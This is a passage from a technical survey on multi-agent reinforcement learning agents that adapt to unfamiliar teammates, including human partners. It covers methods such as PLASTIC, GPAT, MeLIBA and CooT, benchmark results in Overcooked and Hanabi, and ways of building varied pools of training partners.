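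Their model also assumes that a partner's choices in different states are independent. The individual results of their human study count against this. By the fifth try, 22 of the 23 pairs had settled on a good arm in both of the first task's two-option contexts. Of these, 20 had chosen the left-hand good arm in both contexts or the right-hand one in both, whereas independent choices would have produced about 14. An agent could use such a habit. Suppose there are three contexts with two good arms each, and every partner either always chooses the left-hand good arm or always chooses the right-hand one. An agent that treats the contexts separately can expect 1.5 misses on its first pass through them, while one that knows about the habit can expect 0.5, because the first context shows which arm the partner will choose in the other two.

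### Keeping a store of past partners

An agent can also keep what it learned about each past partner whole, instead of dividing the network, and look for the closest match when it meets a new one. Barrett and colleagues' algorithm, PLASTIC, does this in two ways. PLASTIC-Model stores a predictive model of each past teammate and plans its moves by simulating what would happen next. PLASTIC-Policy stores a policy for playing with each past team and follows the one for the team that its current teammates seem most likely to match.

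Both versions maintain a weight for each stored teammate. Under Bayes' rule, a teammate whose model gave zero probability to an action would drop out for good the first time the real teammate took that action. That is too harsh when none of the stored models is exactly right. Barrett and colleagues use a gentler update,

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \big(1 - \eta\,(1 - P(b \mid m, s))\big)$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of model $m$, $P(b \mid m, s)$ is the probability that it gave to the observed action $b$, and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, a completely wrong prediction costs a model 10% of its weight before the weights are rescaled.

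PLASTIC-Model was tested in a pursuit game in which four predators have to surround a randomly moving prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The teammates were programs that students had written for a course assignment, without designing them to work with unfamiliar partners. The agent first used four hand-written models, none of which described the students' programs. Its teams caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when a teammate that played exactly as the student had intended took the agent's place. Evidently, the agent could plan with imperfect models of the right general kind, and its better planning more than made up for its unfamiliarity with its teammates.

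The agent then learned a model of each of 29 student teams by watching that team for 50,000 steps. When Barrett and colleagues removed the model of the team it was playing with, the agent caught fewer prey than with all 29 models, but more than an agent that copied its teammates. It also caught more than the copying agent when playing with teams from a different year's class, none of which it had modelled.

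If the agent can watch a new teammate briefly before play, it can combine that data with data from past teammates. *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (Barrett, Stone and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method for this called TwoStageTransfer. The method first considers each past teammate's data separately and finds the weight that best predicts the new teammate. It then adds the data sets one at a time, most useful first, readjusting each one's weight as it is added. The result is a single model of the new teammate. With 100 steps of data from the new teammate and 50,000 from each of the 28 others, adding this model to the agent's stored models improved results over the stored models alone. Cutting the 100 steps to 10 made no statistically significant difference. Multi-task learning is especially useful here because past teammates supply nearly all the data, and the new teammate's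 data only has to show which of them it resembles.

In the soccer experiments, PLASTIC-Policy ranked the correct team first 90% of the time after five attacks, and its scoring rate soon matched that of an agent that knew the team in advance. The trial-and-error agent took about 1,750 attacks to equal the single shared policy in the smaller game, because it learned only from whether each attack ended in a goal, while PLASTIC-Policy updated its weights after every action. But PLASTIC-Policy had already learned a policy for each of the seven teams, using 100,000 attacks per team. The soccer results therefore show that it can recognise a team it has met before. Only the pursuit results are evidence about how an agent handles teams it has never met.

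PLASTIC also assumes that teammates don't change their behaviour. Accumulated evidence in favour of one stored partner can be hard to overturn. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an Overcooked agent infers which strategy its partner is following. When the experimenters swapped the partner halfway through an episode, a version of the agent with static beliefs remained committed to the first partner's strategy.

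### Combining stored policies

A new partner may call for something from several old policies. If one past teammate left the ego agent to chop onions and another left it to chop tomatoes, a new teammate who only washes dishes leaves it to do both, and neither stored policy covers that. Single-agent learning has a method for such cases, *generalized policy improvement*. The agent estimates how much total reward each stored policy would earn on the new task after each possible first action, and takes the action with the highest estimate under any of them:

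$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \max_i Q_i(s, a')$$

The agent chooses again at every step, so it can switch between policies mid-task. According to *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy.

That guarantee requires estimates that are correct for the new task. Such estimates are easy to get when only the reward changes. If the agent has recorded how many red, orange and yellow objects each policy tends to collect, it can calculate the policy's value under any new set of rewards for those objects. With a new partner, the rewards stay the same but the transition probabilities $T_p$ change. The recorded counts are then wrong because they include objects that the old partner's actions brought in.

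Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, reduce this error without removing it. Their algorithm, GPAT, values the stored policies by the ego agent's own contribution, or *difference reward*:

$$\Delta r = r(s, a, b) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[r(s, a', b)\big]$$

The second term is the average reward the team would have received if the ego agent had acted at random. Subtracting it keeps a policy from getting credit for what an old teammate did. If the teammate picks up an object, the team earns 1 point either way, so the difference is zero. If the ego agent picks it up, and one in four random moves would also have picked it up, the difference is 0.75.

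In one example, the ego agent has one policy for collecting red objects and another for orange, and its new teammate prefers yellow. Once the red objects are gone, the agent should switch to orange. With ordinary team rewards, it valued the red policy at 0.719 and the orange policy at 0.320, because the red policy's value still included rewards for everything else the old teammate would have gathered. With difference rewards, the values were 0.298 and 0.564, and the agent switched.

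Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT with two stored policies in each game. They compared it with a single policy trained with both past teams, the better of the two stored policies, and an equal mixture of the two stored policies. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the score an agent reached after training with the new team.

| New team | GPAT | Single policy | Better stored policy | Equal mixture |
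|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half of the stored skills useful | 95.9 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| Foraging, all stored skills useful | 94.5 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Foraging, no stored skill useful | 69.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Predators and prey | 86.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 61.6 |
| Overcooked | 35.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

In Overcooked, the past partners preferred onions or tomatoes, and the new one preferred dishes. The single policy had learned during training to put both ingredients in the pot, but with the new partner it added neither often enough. GPAT did far better, though it still fell well short of an agent trained with that partner. Nigam and colleagues label the "better stored policy" column PLASTIC, but they skip the inference step and assume that the agent has already found the best match. The column therefore measures the performance lost by using only one stored policy at a time,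 and doesn't test Barrett and colleagues' way of choosing one.

GPAT came last when none of its stored policies was useful. Both stored policies collected red or orange objects, but the new teammate left the yellow ones. GPAT did worse with the difference rewards than without them, when it reached 76.7%. If a designer can't tell in advance whether the stored policies cover the new partner, the single policy would be safer in this case but much worse in Overcooked.

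GPAT chooses from the current state alone, so it meets the definition of zero-shot coordination that forbids any adjustment to the partner during play. It works in these games because the state shows which objects the teammate hasn't taken, and therefore what still needs doing. In context B of the arms game, the state gives no such information. A policy stored from a partner who pulled arm 2 gives that arm a value of 1, and a policy stored from a partner who pulled arm 4 does the same for arm 4. Difference rewards don't break the tie, so the agent's expected score is again 0.5. Combining old policies helps the agent divide work with a new partner, but the agent has to watch what the partner does to learn an arbitrary convention. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, proposes extending GPAT to infer a description of new teammates from play and use it to value the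 agent's options.

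## Can an agent learn how to adapt to a new partner?

An agent can learn a partner's conventions by playing with that partner and training on the results, but ordinary training is much too slow for a first meeting. In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paired Hanabi agents with partners trained by other methods, and the agents needed millions of games to adapt well. Meta-learning does the slow training before the meeting. The agent practises adapting to many partners so that it can adapt to a new one within a few games, or even a few moves.

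### What ordinary training costs

One of the Hanabi agents was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions by having the agent treat its partner's past moves as random. In the most varied of the three groups that Nekoei and colleagues assembled, this agent scored 24 out of 25 points with a copy of itself and 19 with an agent from an earlier stage of the same method. With three agents trained by other methods, it scored 8, 5 and 0.

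To measure how quickly a learner makes up such a deficit, they use *adaptation regret*, the total number of points it loses while adapting. Let $C_j^*$ be the best score possible with partner $j$, and let $C_{ij}^t$ be what learner $i$ scores with that partner in game $t$. The regret after $T$ games is

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\Big]$$

In their main results, $C_j^*$ is 25 for every partner. Suppose one learner scores 5 in each of its first 100 games and 25 in every game after that. Its regret climbs to 2,000 and stays there. Another learner scores 15 in every game, so its regret grows by 10 a game. It has less regret at first, but reaches 2,000 at the 200th game and keeps going up. Regret reflects both how well a learner starts and how fast it improves, and the ranking can depend on how many games are counted.

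The ranking changed during the experiments. Every learner continued training with its fixed partners by independent Q-learning, a simple method that treats the partner as part of the environment. With the most varied group of partners, an agent that had used this method from the start began level with the Off-Belief agent, was ahead after 20,000 games and was behind after 200,000. So the Off-Belief agent's skill with strangers who had trained the same way did not make it a faster learner. Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the amount of stored experience greatly affected how fast the agents adapted, but no agent adapted well to a group of partners in fewer than thousands of games. None of these agents had practised adapting, so the results don't show how fast an agent with such practice could adapt.

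### Adapting with fixed weights

A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. The hidden state can keep track of what has happened and affect the network's actions, even after the weights stop changing. In 2016, two research groups, one of which called its method RL², trained such networks on many single-player tasks. The weights came to encode a quick learning procedure, and the hidden state held what that procedure had learned so far.

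In 2021, Charakorn and colleagues applied this approach to partners, to their knowledge for the first time in ad hoc teamwork. In their lever game, a player can't reuse a lever until it has used all five, so each partner's pattern is one of 120 possible orders. They trained the agent with 60 of these partners and tested it with the other 60, in episodes of 50 steps. The agent never sees which lever its partner pulls. In their second game, a speaker sees which of five landmarks holds the reward and sends one of five signals, and a listener then picks a landmark. Each partner has its own code matching the five signals to the five landmarks, so there are again 120 partners.

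One experiment compared networks that received different information at each step. A network that received the last reward and its own previous action averaged 35.03 points out of 50 with unseen partners in the lever game, and 34.94 in the speaker-listener game. Networks that didn't receive the reward scored below 10, the average for random play.

Training could make an agent worse than random because of how the partners were divided. At any step, exactly a fifth of the 120 partners pull any given lever, so any policy with no information about its partner averages exactly 10 points over all 120. If training raises its score above 10 with 60 of them, its score with the other 60 must fall below 10 by the same amount. The networks without the reward could learn only the quirks of their training partners.

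The full network scored 35, which shows that it did adapt, but a careful player could do better. At the start of each cycle of five pulls, the player could choose at random among the orders that fit every hit and miss so far, then play that order. Each position in the order has five possible levers and every miss rules one out, so the player misses at most twice on average before finding the right one. Over five positions, the player loses at most ten points on average, for an expected score of at least 40.

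The choice of training partners also mattered. Charakorn and colleagues trained the agent with 45, 30 or 15 partners, keeping the total amount of play the same, and it did worse with unseen partners as the number of training partners fell. They also trained it with 60 similar partners, so that some lever sequences and some pairs of signal and landmark never came up in training. The agent scored as well as before with its training partners, but much worse with unseen ones.

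All of these partners followed fixed, programmed patterns. For a harder test, Charakorn and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners together from scratch, using the same recurrent network, and then matched their meta-learning agent with these learners. The table gives the average scores out of 50.

| Pairing | Lever game | Speaker-listener game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner with its own training partner | 48.75 | 38.80 |
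| Independent learners from different pairs | 13.80 | 10.42 |
| Meta-learning agents from separate runs | 30.02 | 30.84 |
| Meta-learning agent with an independent learner | 32.62 | 25.63 |

The independent learners also had a memory, but each had trained with only one partner, so training did not reward using it to tell partners apart. The meta-learning agent could work reasonably well with the independent learners even though it had trained only with programmed partners.

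The agent could also cope with a change of partner mid-episode, although this never happened in training. In the speaker-listener game, however, it adapted to later partners much more slowly than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate an all-zero hidden state with a new partner. After a switch, the hidden state still contained information about the old partner. The lever game showed no such slowdown.

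Both games make adaptation easier than usual because the agent finds out at every step whether its last choice was right. In Overcooked, by contrast, a pair may work for dozens of steps before it receives any reward.

### Learning to predict the partner

When rewards are rare, an agent can still learn from what its partner does. Zintgraf and colleagues used this idea in MeLIBA, another method from 2021, which describes each partner by two sets of numbers. The partner's *character*, $m$, never changes, and might represent which colour of coin the partner likes to collect. Its *mental state*, $m_t$, can change at every step, and might represent how often the ego agent has cooperated so far. A recurrent network called the encoder learns from practice to turn the history into an approximate belief $q_t$ about both, consisting of a mean and a spread for each number.

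A second network, the decoder, uses these numbers to predict what the partner will do in the rest of the episode. Training favours beliefs that lead to accurate predictions, and discourages large changes of belief from one step to the next. Roughly, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\Big[\sum_{k>t} \log p(b_k \mid s_k, m, m_k)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)$$

where $b_k$ is the partner's action at step $k$ and the KL term measures how far the new belief has moved from the previous one. The policy is a separate network that receives the state of the game and the belief. Because the belief includes the spreads, the policy can act differently when the agent is still unsure about its partner. In the experiments, the encoder learned only from predicting actions, and reinforcement learning trained only the policy.

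Zintgraf and colleagues first tried MeLIBA on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. The game is competitive rather than cooperative, but it is small enough to show what the network has learned. If only one driver swerves, that driver earns 0 points and the other earns 8. Both earn 1 if both swerve, and both lose 1 if they crash. The three programmed opponents swerve after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The best plan over 13 rounds is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves, which reveals its type. After that, the agent should swerve just often enough to make the opponent swerve, and then go straight.

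MeLIBA learned this plan using one number to represent the opponent's character and another for its mental state. The first number separated the three opponents within a round or two, and the second tracked how many times the opponent had swerved. A version without the mental state did worse, as did LIOM, an earlier method whose policy receives one random sample from the belief and so gets no information about how uncertain the belief is. An RL² agent also learned the best plan, so predicting the opponent gave no advantage in a game this simple.

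MeLIBA outperformed RL² in Treasure Hunt, a cooperative game on a 10-by-10 grid. Two players collect coloured coins for 0.1 points each and take them to a bank. They gain another point there if the colours match and lose one if they don't. Two of the three programmed partners each collect one colour, and the third alternates. A partner waits if its colour isn't available, so the ego agent does best by collecting the other coins. MeLIBA averaged 10.1 points, compared with 7.7 for RL² and 1.3 for a policy that couldn't adapt. A simple classifier could identify the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's belief, but less reliably from RL²'s hidden state. MeLIBA did about as well without the mental state, scoring 10.0, and LIOM scored 10.2.

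In both games, the test partners were of the same three types as the training partners, so the experiments show that MeLIBA can quickly recognise a familiar kind of partner. Charakorn and colleagues' test with 60 new partners is better evidence about unfamiliar partners, although these also came from the same small family of patterns as the partners in training.

### Reading a record of earlier games

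More recent agents often use a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can use a long record of play without first compressing it into a hidden state. When an agent changes its behaviour in response to such a record while its weights stay fixed, this is a form of *in-context adaptation*.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, treat each partner's behaviour as a task and train a transformer on examples of best responses. They start with 36 Overcooked partners, many of which have hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes. Each partner comes with a best response. A training example consists of a record $C$ of five episodes that a partner played with its best response, a situation $s$ from elsewhere in the data, and the action $\hat a$ that the best response would take in that situation. Training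 minimises

$$-\log M_\theta(\hat a \mid s, C)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the right action. Because the situation doesn't follow on from the record, the network can't succeed by simply continuing the sequence. It has to work out from the record how this partner plays.

With a new partner, CooT starts with an empty record and adds each episode as it finishes. Once the record holds five episodes, each new one replaces the oldest. One difference from training is that the early episodes contain CooT's own poorly coordinated play, whereas the training records came from an agent that had already adapted to its partner.

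Wang and colleagues tested CooT in five kitchens, with 10 or 15 unseen partners in each and 50 episodes per partner. They compared it with several alternatives:

- HSP trains one policy with a whole population of partners.
- Cloning imitates the same best-response actions as CooT, but without any record of past play.
- HSP-meta gives HSP an encoder that compresses recent episodes into a short summary. The idea comes from PEARL, a meta-learning method for single agents, so this is a comparison with a relative of PEARL and not with PEARL itself.
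- PACE, a method that Ma, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also uses an encoder, and trains a further component to identify which training partner it is playing with.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Cloning | HSP-meta | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 | 29.8 | 33.9 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 30.2 | 4.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
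| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 | 113.2 | 124.1 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 36.0 |

On average, CooT earned 57% of what a best response earned with the same partner, compared with 44% for HSP. HSP scored slightly higher in the Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, although the differences were within the variation between training runs.

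The cloning column helps separate the effect of adaptation from that of good training examples. In Bothway Coordination, where the two cooks mostly work in separate areas, cloning scored almost as much as CooT, so the best-response examples explain nearly all of CooT's lead over HSP there. In Coordination Ring with several recipes, cloning scored 9.0 and CooT 46.0. A recurrent version of cloning, which remembered events within the current episode, scored 22.0. A record of earlier episodes seems to matter most when the cooks have to agree on what to make.

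HSP-meta and PACE both did worse than plain HSP on average, although they had more information about their partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to reproduce everything in an episode and so loses the details that matter for coordination. PACE also tries to match a new partner to one from training, which may mislead it when none of those is similar. These are hypotheses, and Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. They did try seven configurations of HSP-meta, but the one that worked best in Coordination Ring did worse overall than the original.

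They also let HSP keep training with each new partner. Over 50 episodes this raised its average score only from 56.2 to 56.3, and higher learning rates made it worse. This agrees with Nekoei and colleagues' findings in Hanabi, where 50 games would be a negligible amount of training.

CooT's scores rose over roughly its first 15 episodes with a partner and then held steady, except in the kitchen with several recipes, where they kept rising to the end. When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced one partner with another, CooT took one to six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. After about six episodes, the record no longer contains any with the old partner. CooT therefore has a simple way to forget, which the recurrent agent in the speaker-listener game lacked. A longer record wasn't always better. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 33.9 points with a one-episode record,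 41.1 with five episodes and 36.0 with seven. Its score also fell when the experimenters shuffled the steps in the training records, so the order of events evidently carries useful information.

In the football test, three attackers played against a defender and a goalkeeper, and CooT controlled one of the attackers. With ten unseen pairs of teammates, CooT's team scored 2.50 goals per episode, compared with 1.97 for cloning and 1.46 for HSP. The results varied a good deal across the three training runs, so CooT's lead over cloning is uncertain. The test did not include HSP-meta or PACE.

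CooT's lead was clearer with people. In Coordination Ring, 36 participants played eight rounds with each of four agents. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with an agent trained on a different population of partners (MEP), 51.0 with cloning and 40.5 with HSP. Half of them chose CooT as their favourite partner, but they rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP, at 3.1 against 2.9. People also learn over eight rounds, so they may have scored higher with CooT partly because they found it easier to adapt to.

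### A benchmark where agents did not improve

In October 2026, Jing and colleagues reported much worse results for in-context adaptation, also in a version of Overcooked. They tested two methods that had worked well on single-player tasks. *Algorithm Distillation* trains a transformer on complete learning histories, in which an ordinary agent progresses from random to skilled play with one partner. The transformer learns to predict that agent's next action, in the hope that it will reproduce the improvement as well as the individual moves. The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* uses a record of play to predict what the skilled agent would do, without imitating how it learned. CooT builds on this second method.

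Jing and colleagues trained agents with partners that had been trained by reinforcement learning, then tested them with four families of hand-written programs. One family looks up the recipe and follows it, another stays in its own part of the kitchen, a third specialises in one stage of the work, and the last does whatever seems most useful at the moment. Each test lasted 100 episodes. In six familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 7.4, the same as random play. In two unfamiliar kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, while random play scored 8.0.

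The results for individual kitchens are more mixed than these averages suggest. In five of the six familiar kitchens, both methods matched or beat random play. In the sixth, they averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while random play scored zero. The trained agents scored below zero because they made wrong deliveries, which lose 20 points each, whereas a random agent rarely delivers anything.

The scores over time are stronger evidence against adaptation than the averages. They stayed almost flat in nearly every setting, with the last 20 episodes little better than the first 20. Larger networks brought modest gains, and replacing the transformer with a recurrent network made little difference. An offline form of meta-RL, which learned to maximise reward from the same data, didn't adapt noticeably better, so the problem isn't specific to one training method. It averaged 8.3 points in the familiar kitchens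 and 3.4 in the unfamiliar ones.

### What might explain the difference

CooT and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer are so similar in design that the explanation probably lies in the conditions of the tests.

| | CooT's Overcooked tests | Benchmark by Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training partners | Products of reinforcement learning, many with hidden preferences | Products of several reinforcement learning methods |
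| Test partners | Unseen partners with hidden preferences | Hand-written programs |
| View | The whole kitchen | A 5-by-5 area around the agent |
| Training records | Episodes played by best responses | Learning histories, with the first 100 steps of each 400-step episode |
| Usual length of record | 5 episodes | 500 steps, or about 5 short episodes |

The difference in partners is the most obvious possible explanation. CooT's test partners often acted differently from its training partners, but both came from the same general procedure. The benchmark's test partners were hand-written programs that typically chose a different action from the training partners in more than half of all situations. To check how much this mattered, Jing and colleagues tested the agents with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning instead. Scores rose moderately, but the agents still improved little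 from episode to episode. Unfamiliar partners can therefore explain some of the low scores, but not the general lack of adaptation.

Limited vision may matter more. An agent that sees only a 5-by-5 area often can't see its partner. Starting positions are random and the recipe changes after each delivery, so it is harder to tell whether the partner is following a preference or reacting to something out of view. Giving the transformers their partner's previous action reduced the losses in the worst kitchen, from −7.9 to −3.6 and from −15.9 to −11.8, but their scores stayed flat over time. Jing and colleagues conclude that missing information isn't the main problem. That may be too strong, because an agent can't infer much about its partner's plans from "moved left" without knowing where the partner was or what it was carrying.

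The training data also differ. CooT learned from complete examples of skilled cooperation, whereas the benchmark's records contain only the opening of each game, where even a skilled pair earns about 40 points, or two deliveries. But extending the record to 10,000 steps improved results only modestly, so the amount of evidence can't be the only problem.

The benchmark may also leave little room for adaptation to raise scores. The most capable family of partner programs can run the kitchen alone, and an agent playing randomly with it earned 35 to 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens. With the two least capable families, the trained agents scored zero in those kitchens. The two transformers had identical averages in all four, which suggests that their partners were making nearly all the deliveries. Wang and colleagues compare each score with a best response's score and leave out partners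 with whom even a best response earns nothing. But this benchmark's main comparison is with random play, so it is hard to know how many points better adaptation could have added.

Neither study varied how much of the kitchen the agent could see. Retraining CooT with a 5-by-5 view, but the same partners and data, would show how much its success depends on seeing the whole kitchen.

### Inferring the partner's strategy explicitly

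Jing and colleagues suggest that future agents may need a separate component for working out how the partner plays. The Overcooked agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) has such a component. It learns a compact description of the strategies in recorded games, groups similar strategies into clusters, and trains a policy that can respond to each cluster. During play, it weights each cluster by how well that cluster accounts for the partner's behaviour. This agent only has to find the partner's general type, whereas PACE tries to identify an individual training partner.

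The agent uses a *fixed-share* rule to avoid staying committed to an old partner's strategy after a switch. The rule takes a small part of the total weight after every update and spreads it equally over all the strategies. This keeps every strategy's weight high enough to recover quickly.

In the corridor example, the pushy partner steps forward 90% of the time and the polite one 20%. Suppose the partner steps forward ten times in a row, and a polite partner then replaces it and waits at every meeting. Under Bayes' rule, the odds favour "pushy" by about 3.4 million to one at the switch. Each wait divides those odds by eight, so the agent needs eight waits before it considers "polite" more likely. If the agent instead redistributes a tenth of the weight after every observation, "polite" never falls below 5%, and two waits raise it to about 79%.

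The drawback is that the agent can never become quite certain about a partner who doesn't change, so a few unusual actions can mislead it. In an online study, the agent still did better than existing methods with people it had never met. But the fixed-share rule can only shift weight among strategies the agent already has, so it can only respond to a partner whose play fits none of the clusters as if that partner belonged to one of them.

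## Do training partners resemble the partners met later?

Meta-learning assumes that the tasks an agent meets later come from the same distribution as its training tasks. Finn and colleagues could guarantee this for sine waves because they chose the range of heights and shifts themselves. A designer has no such distribution of future collaborators, and so has to create training partners and hope that they are similar enough. A poor match hurts performance. Charakorn and colleagues' agent did worse with strangers after training with fewer or less varied partners, and Jing and colleagues' agents did badly with programs unlike those they had trained with.

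### Different seeds and different levels of skill

Self-play is the easiest way to get training partners. Separate training runs arrive at different conventions by chance, and an agent saved partway through a run plays like a less skilled partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, combined these two kinds of variety in a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. They froze these 96 partners and trained an ego agent with partners drawn at random from this set. The ego agent's network had a memory, so it could adjust to its partner during a game.

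To find out which kind of variety mattered, they trained other ego agents with altered sets of partners. The table shows the average number of soups each ego agent and its test partner delivered per game across five Overcooked kitchens.

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
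| Unseen self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the less skilled versions more than halved the score with the model of human play. Some of that loss may come from having 32 partners instead of 96, but 32 agents with varied designs did better than 32 of the same design, so variety matters too. When all three versions were kept, varying the designs brought no further gain.

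Strouse and colleagues also ran an online study with 114 people. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher with them than either the self-play agent or an agent trained with a model of human play, and people also preferred it as a partner. A pool of agents trained without human data was therefore closer to real people, in the ways that mattered for training, than a model built from a small amount of human data.

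### Partners with hidden preferences

Training pushes every partner in such a pool towards the game's reward, so the pool doesn't represent people who want something else. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found an example in a kitchen game where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many more steps, and every partner that Fictitious Co-Play produced made only onion soup. When the ego agent trained with these partners met one making tomato soup, it added onions to the pot, and the mixed soup earned no reward.

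Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward. (It produced the HSP agent that CooT's designers used for comparison.) The reward depends on events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. If $\phi(s,a,b)$ lists which events happen at a step and $w$ gives each event a positive or negative weight, the partner's reward is

$$R_w(s,a,b) = w \cdot \phi(s,a,b)$$

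The method draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a pair in which the partner maximises $R_w$ while the other player maximises the game's ordinary reward. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues keep only partners that differ in how often they cause each event. The ego agent then trains with this pool to maximise the ordinary reward. When paired with models of human play, scripted partners and people, it earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods, and the people rated it the most helpful partner.

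Yu and colleagues also prove that for any partner policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy. A hidden reward that is always zero satisfies the theorem for every policy, because it makes all policies equally good for the partner. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training with randomly drawn weights will find partners who resemble real people. It also doesn't cover partners who adapt.

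Generating more partners from a pool can leave the pool's gaps unfilled. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method that learns a model of how an existing population behaves and samples new partners from it. When no strategy in the population used tomatoes, none of the new partners used them either, and the resulting agent played poorly with people. With a better population, the method scored 88 with people in one kitchen, compared with 64 for an agent trained on the population directly. Sampling can produce partners that fall between the known ones, but the designer still has to find the main strategies some other way.

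### Covering the responses instead of the behaviours

A designer can't train an agent with every possible partner, but this may be unnecessary, because partners who behave differently can require the same response. Suppose an agent and its partner score a point if they arrive at the same corner of a grid, and neither can see the other. One partner walks straight to corner A. Another wanders about before going there. A third goes to A 55% of the time and to each of the other three corners 15% of the time. With all three, the agent should go to A and wait, so training with a hundred partners who all favoured A would teach it only one response.

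Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, make this idea exact. Let $J(\pi,p)$ be the expected score of ego policy $\pi$ with partner $p$. A set of ego policies $C$ is a *coverage set* if it contains a best response to every possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi \in C} J(\pi,p) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi,p) \quad \text{for every } p$$

A *minimum coverage set* is a coverage set that stops being one if any policy is removed. In the corner game it has four policies, one for each corner. Four training partners, one for each of these responses, would therefore give the ego agent a reason to learn every response it might need.

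Finding such partners is harder than it looks. Many methods search for partners who do well with their own best response and badly with the best responses to other partners. Rahman and colleagues show how this can fail in a version of the corner game with the following scores:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
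| Ego agent at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Ego agent at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Ego agent at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

One such method, LIPO, takes the total score of the matched pairs and subtracts $\alpha$ times the total score of the mismatched pairs. With one partner for each corner, the matched pairs earn $10+10+8+8=36$ and the mismatched pairs earn 48, so the objective is $36-48\alpha$. With two partners who go to A and two who go to B, it is $40-40\alpha$. The second value is higher for every positive $\alpha$, so tuning $\alpha$ cannot make LIPO rank the pool that includes C and D above the one with duplicates.

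Rahman and colleagues propose an algorithm, L-BRDiv, that trains ego policies and partners in pairs. It maximises the matched scores subject to a condition on every two pairs $i$ and $j$:

$$J(\pi_i,p_i) \ge J(\pi_j,p_i) + \tau \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_i,p_i) \ge J(\pi_i,p_j) + \tau$$

Each policy must do better with its own partner than with any other partner, and better with that partner than any other policy does, both by at least $\tau$. Two partners who both go to A break this rule because they are interchangeable. One partner for each corner satisfies it with $\tau = 0.5$, the value used in the experiment, because even the pairs at C and D earn 8, while a mismatched pair earns at most 6.

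L-BRDiv found all four corners, and the two rival methods did not. In a game where two players collect three objects together, it found five of the six possible orders in three of four runs, and four orders in the remaining run. Ego agents trained with its partners did best in three of the four games. In the fourth game, where every mismatch scored zero, the simpler methods also found every convention and L-BRDiv had no advantage.

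In these experiments, L-BRDiv always generated as many partners as there were policies in the minimum coverage set. In a game like Overcooked, nobody knows that number. Even if training covers every response the agent needs, the agent may not be able to tell which one to use. An agent that has trained only with the partner who walks straight to A knows the right response to the partner who wanders, but may not recognise when to use it. Adding partners who need the same response can therefore still be worthwhile, because they teach the agent to recognise more kinds of behaviour.

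### Generating the partners an agent plays badly with

A pool that is fixed in advance may contain many partners the ego agent can already handle and none that expose its weaknesses. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate partners while the ego agent is still learning. Their algorithm, also called ROTATE, looks for partners with high *cooperative regret*, which is the difference between what a best response would earn with partner $p$ and what the ego agent earns:

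$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,p) = J(\mathrm{BR}(p),p) - J(\pi,p)$$

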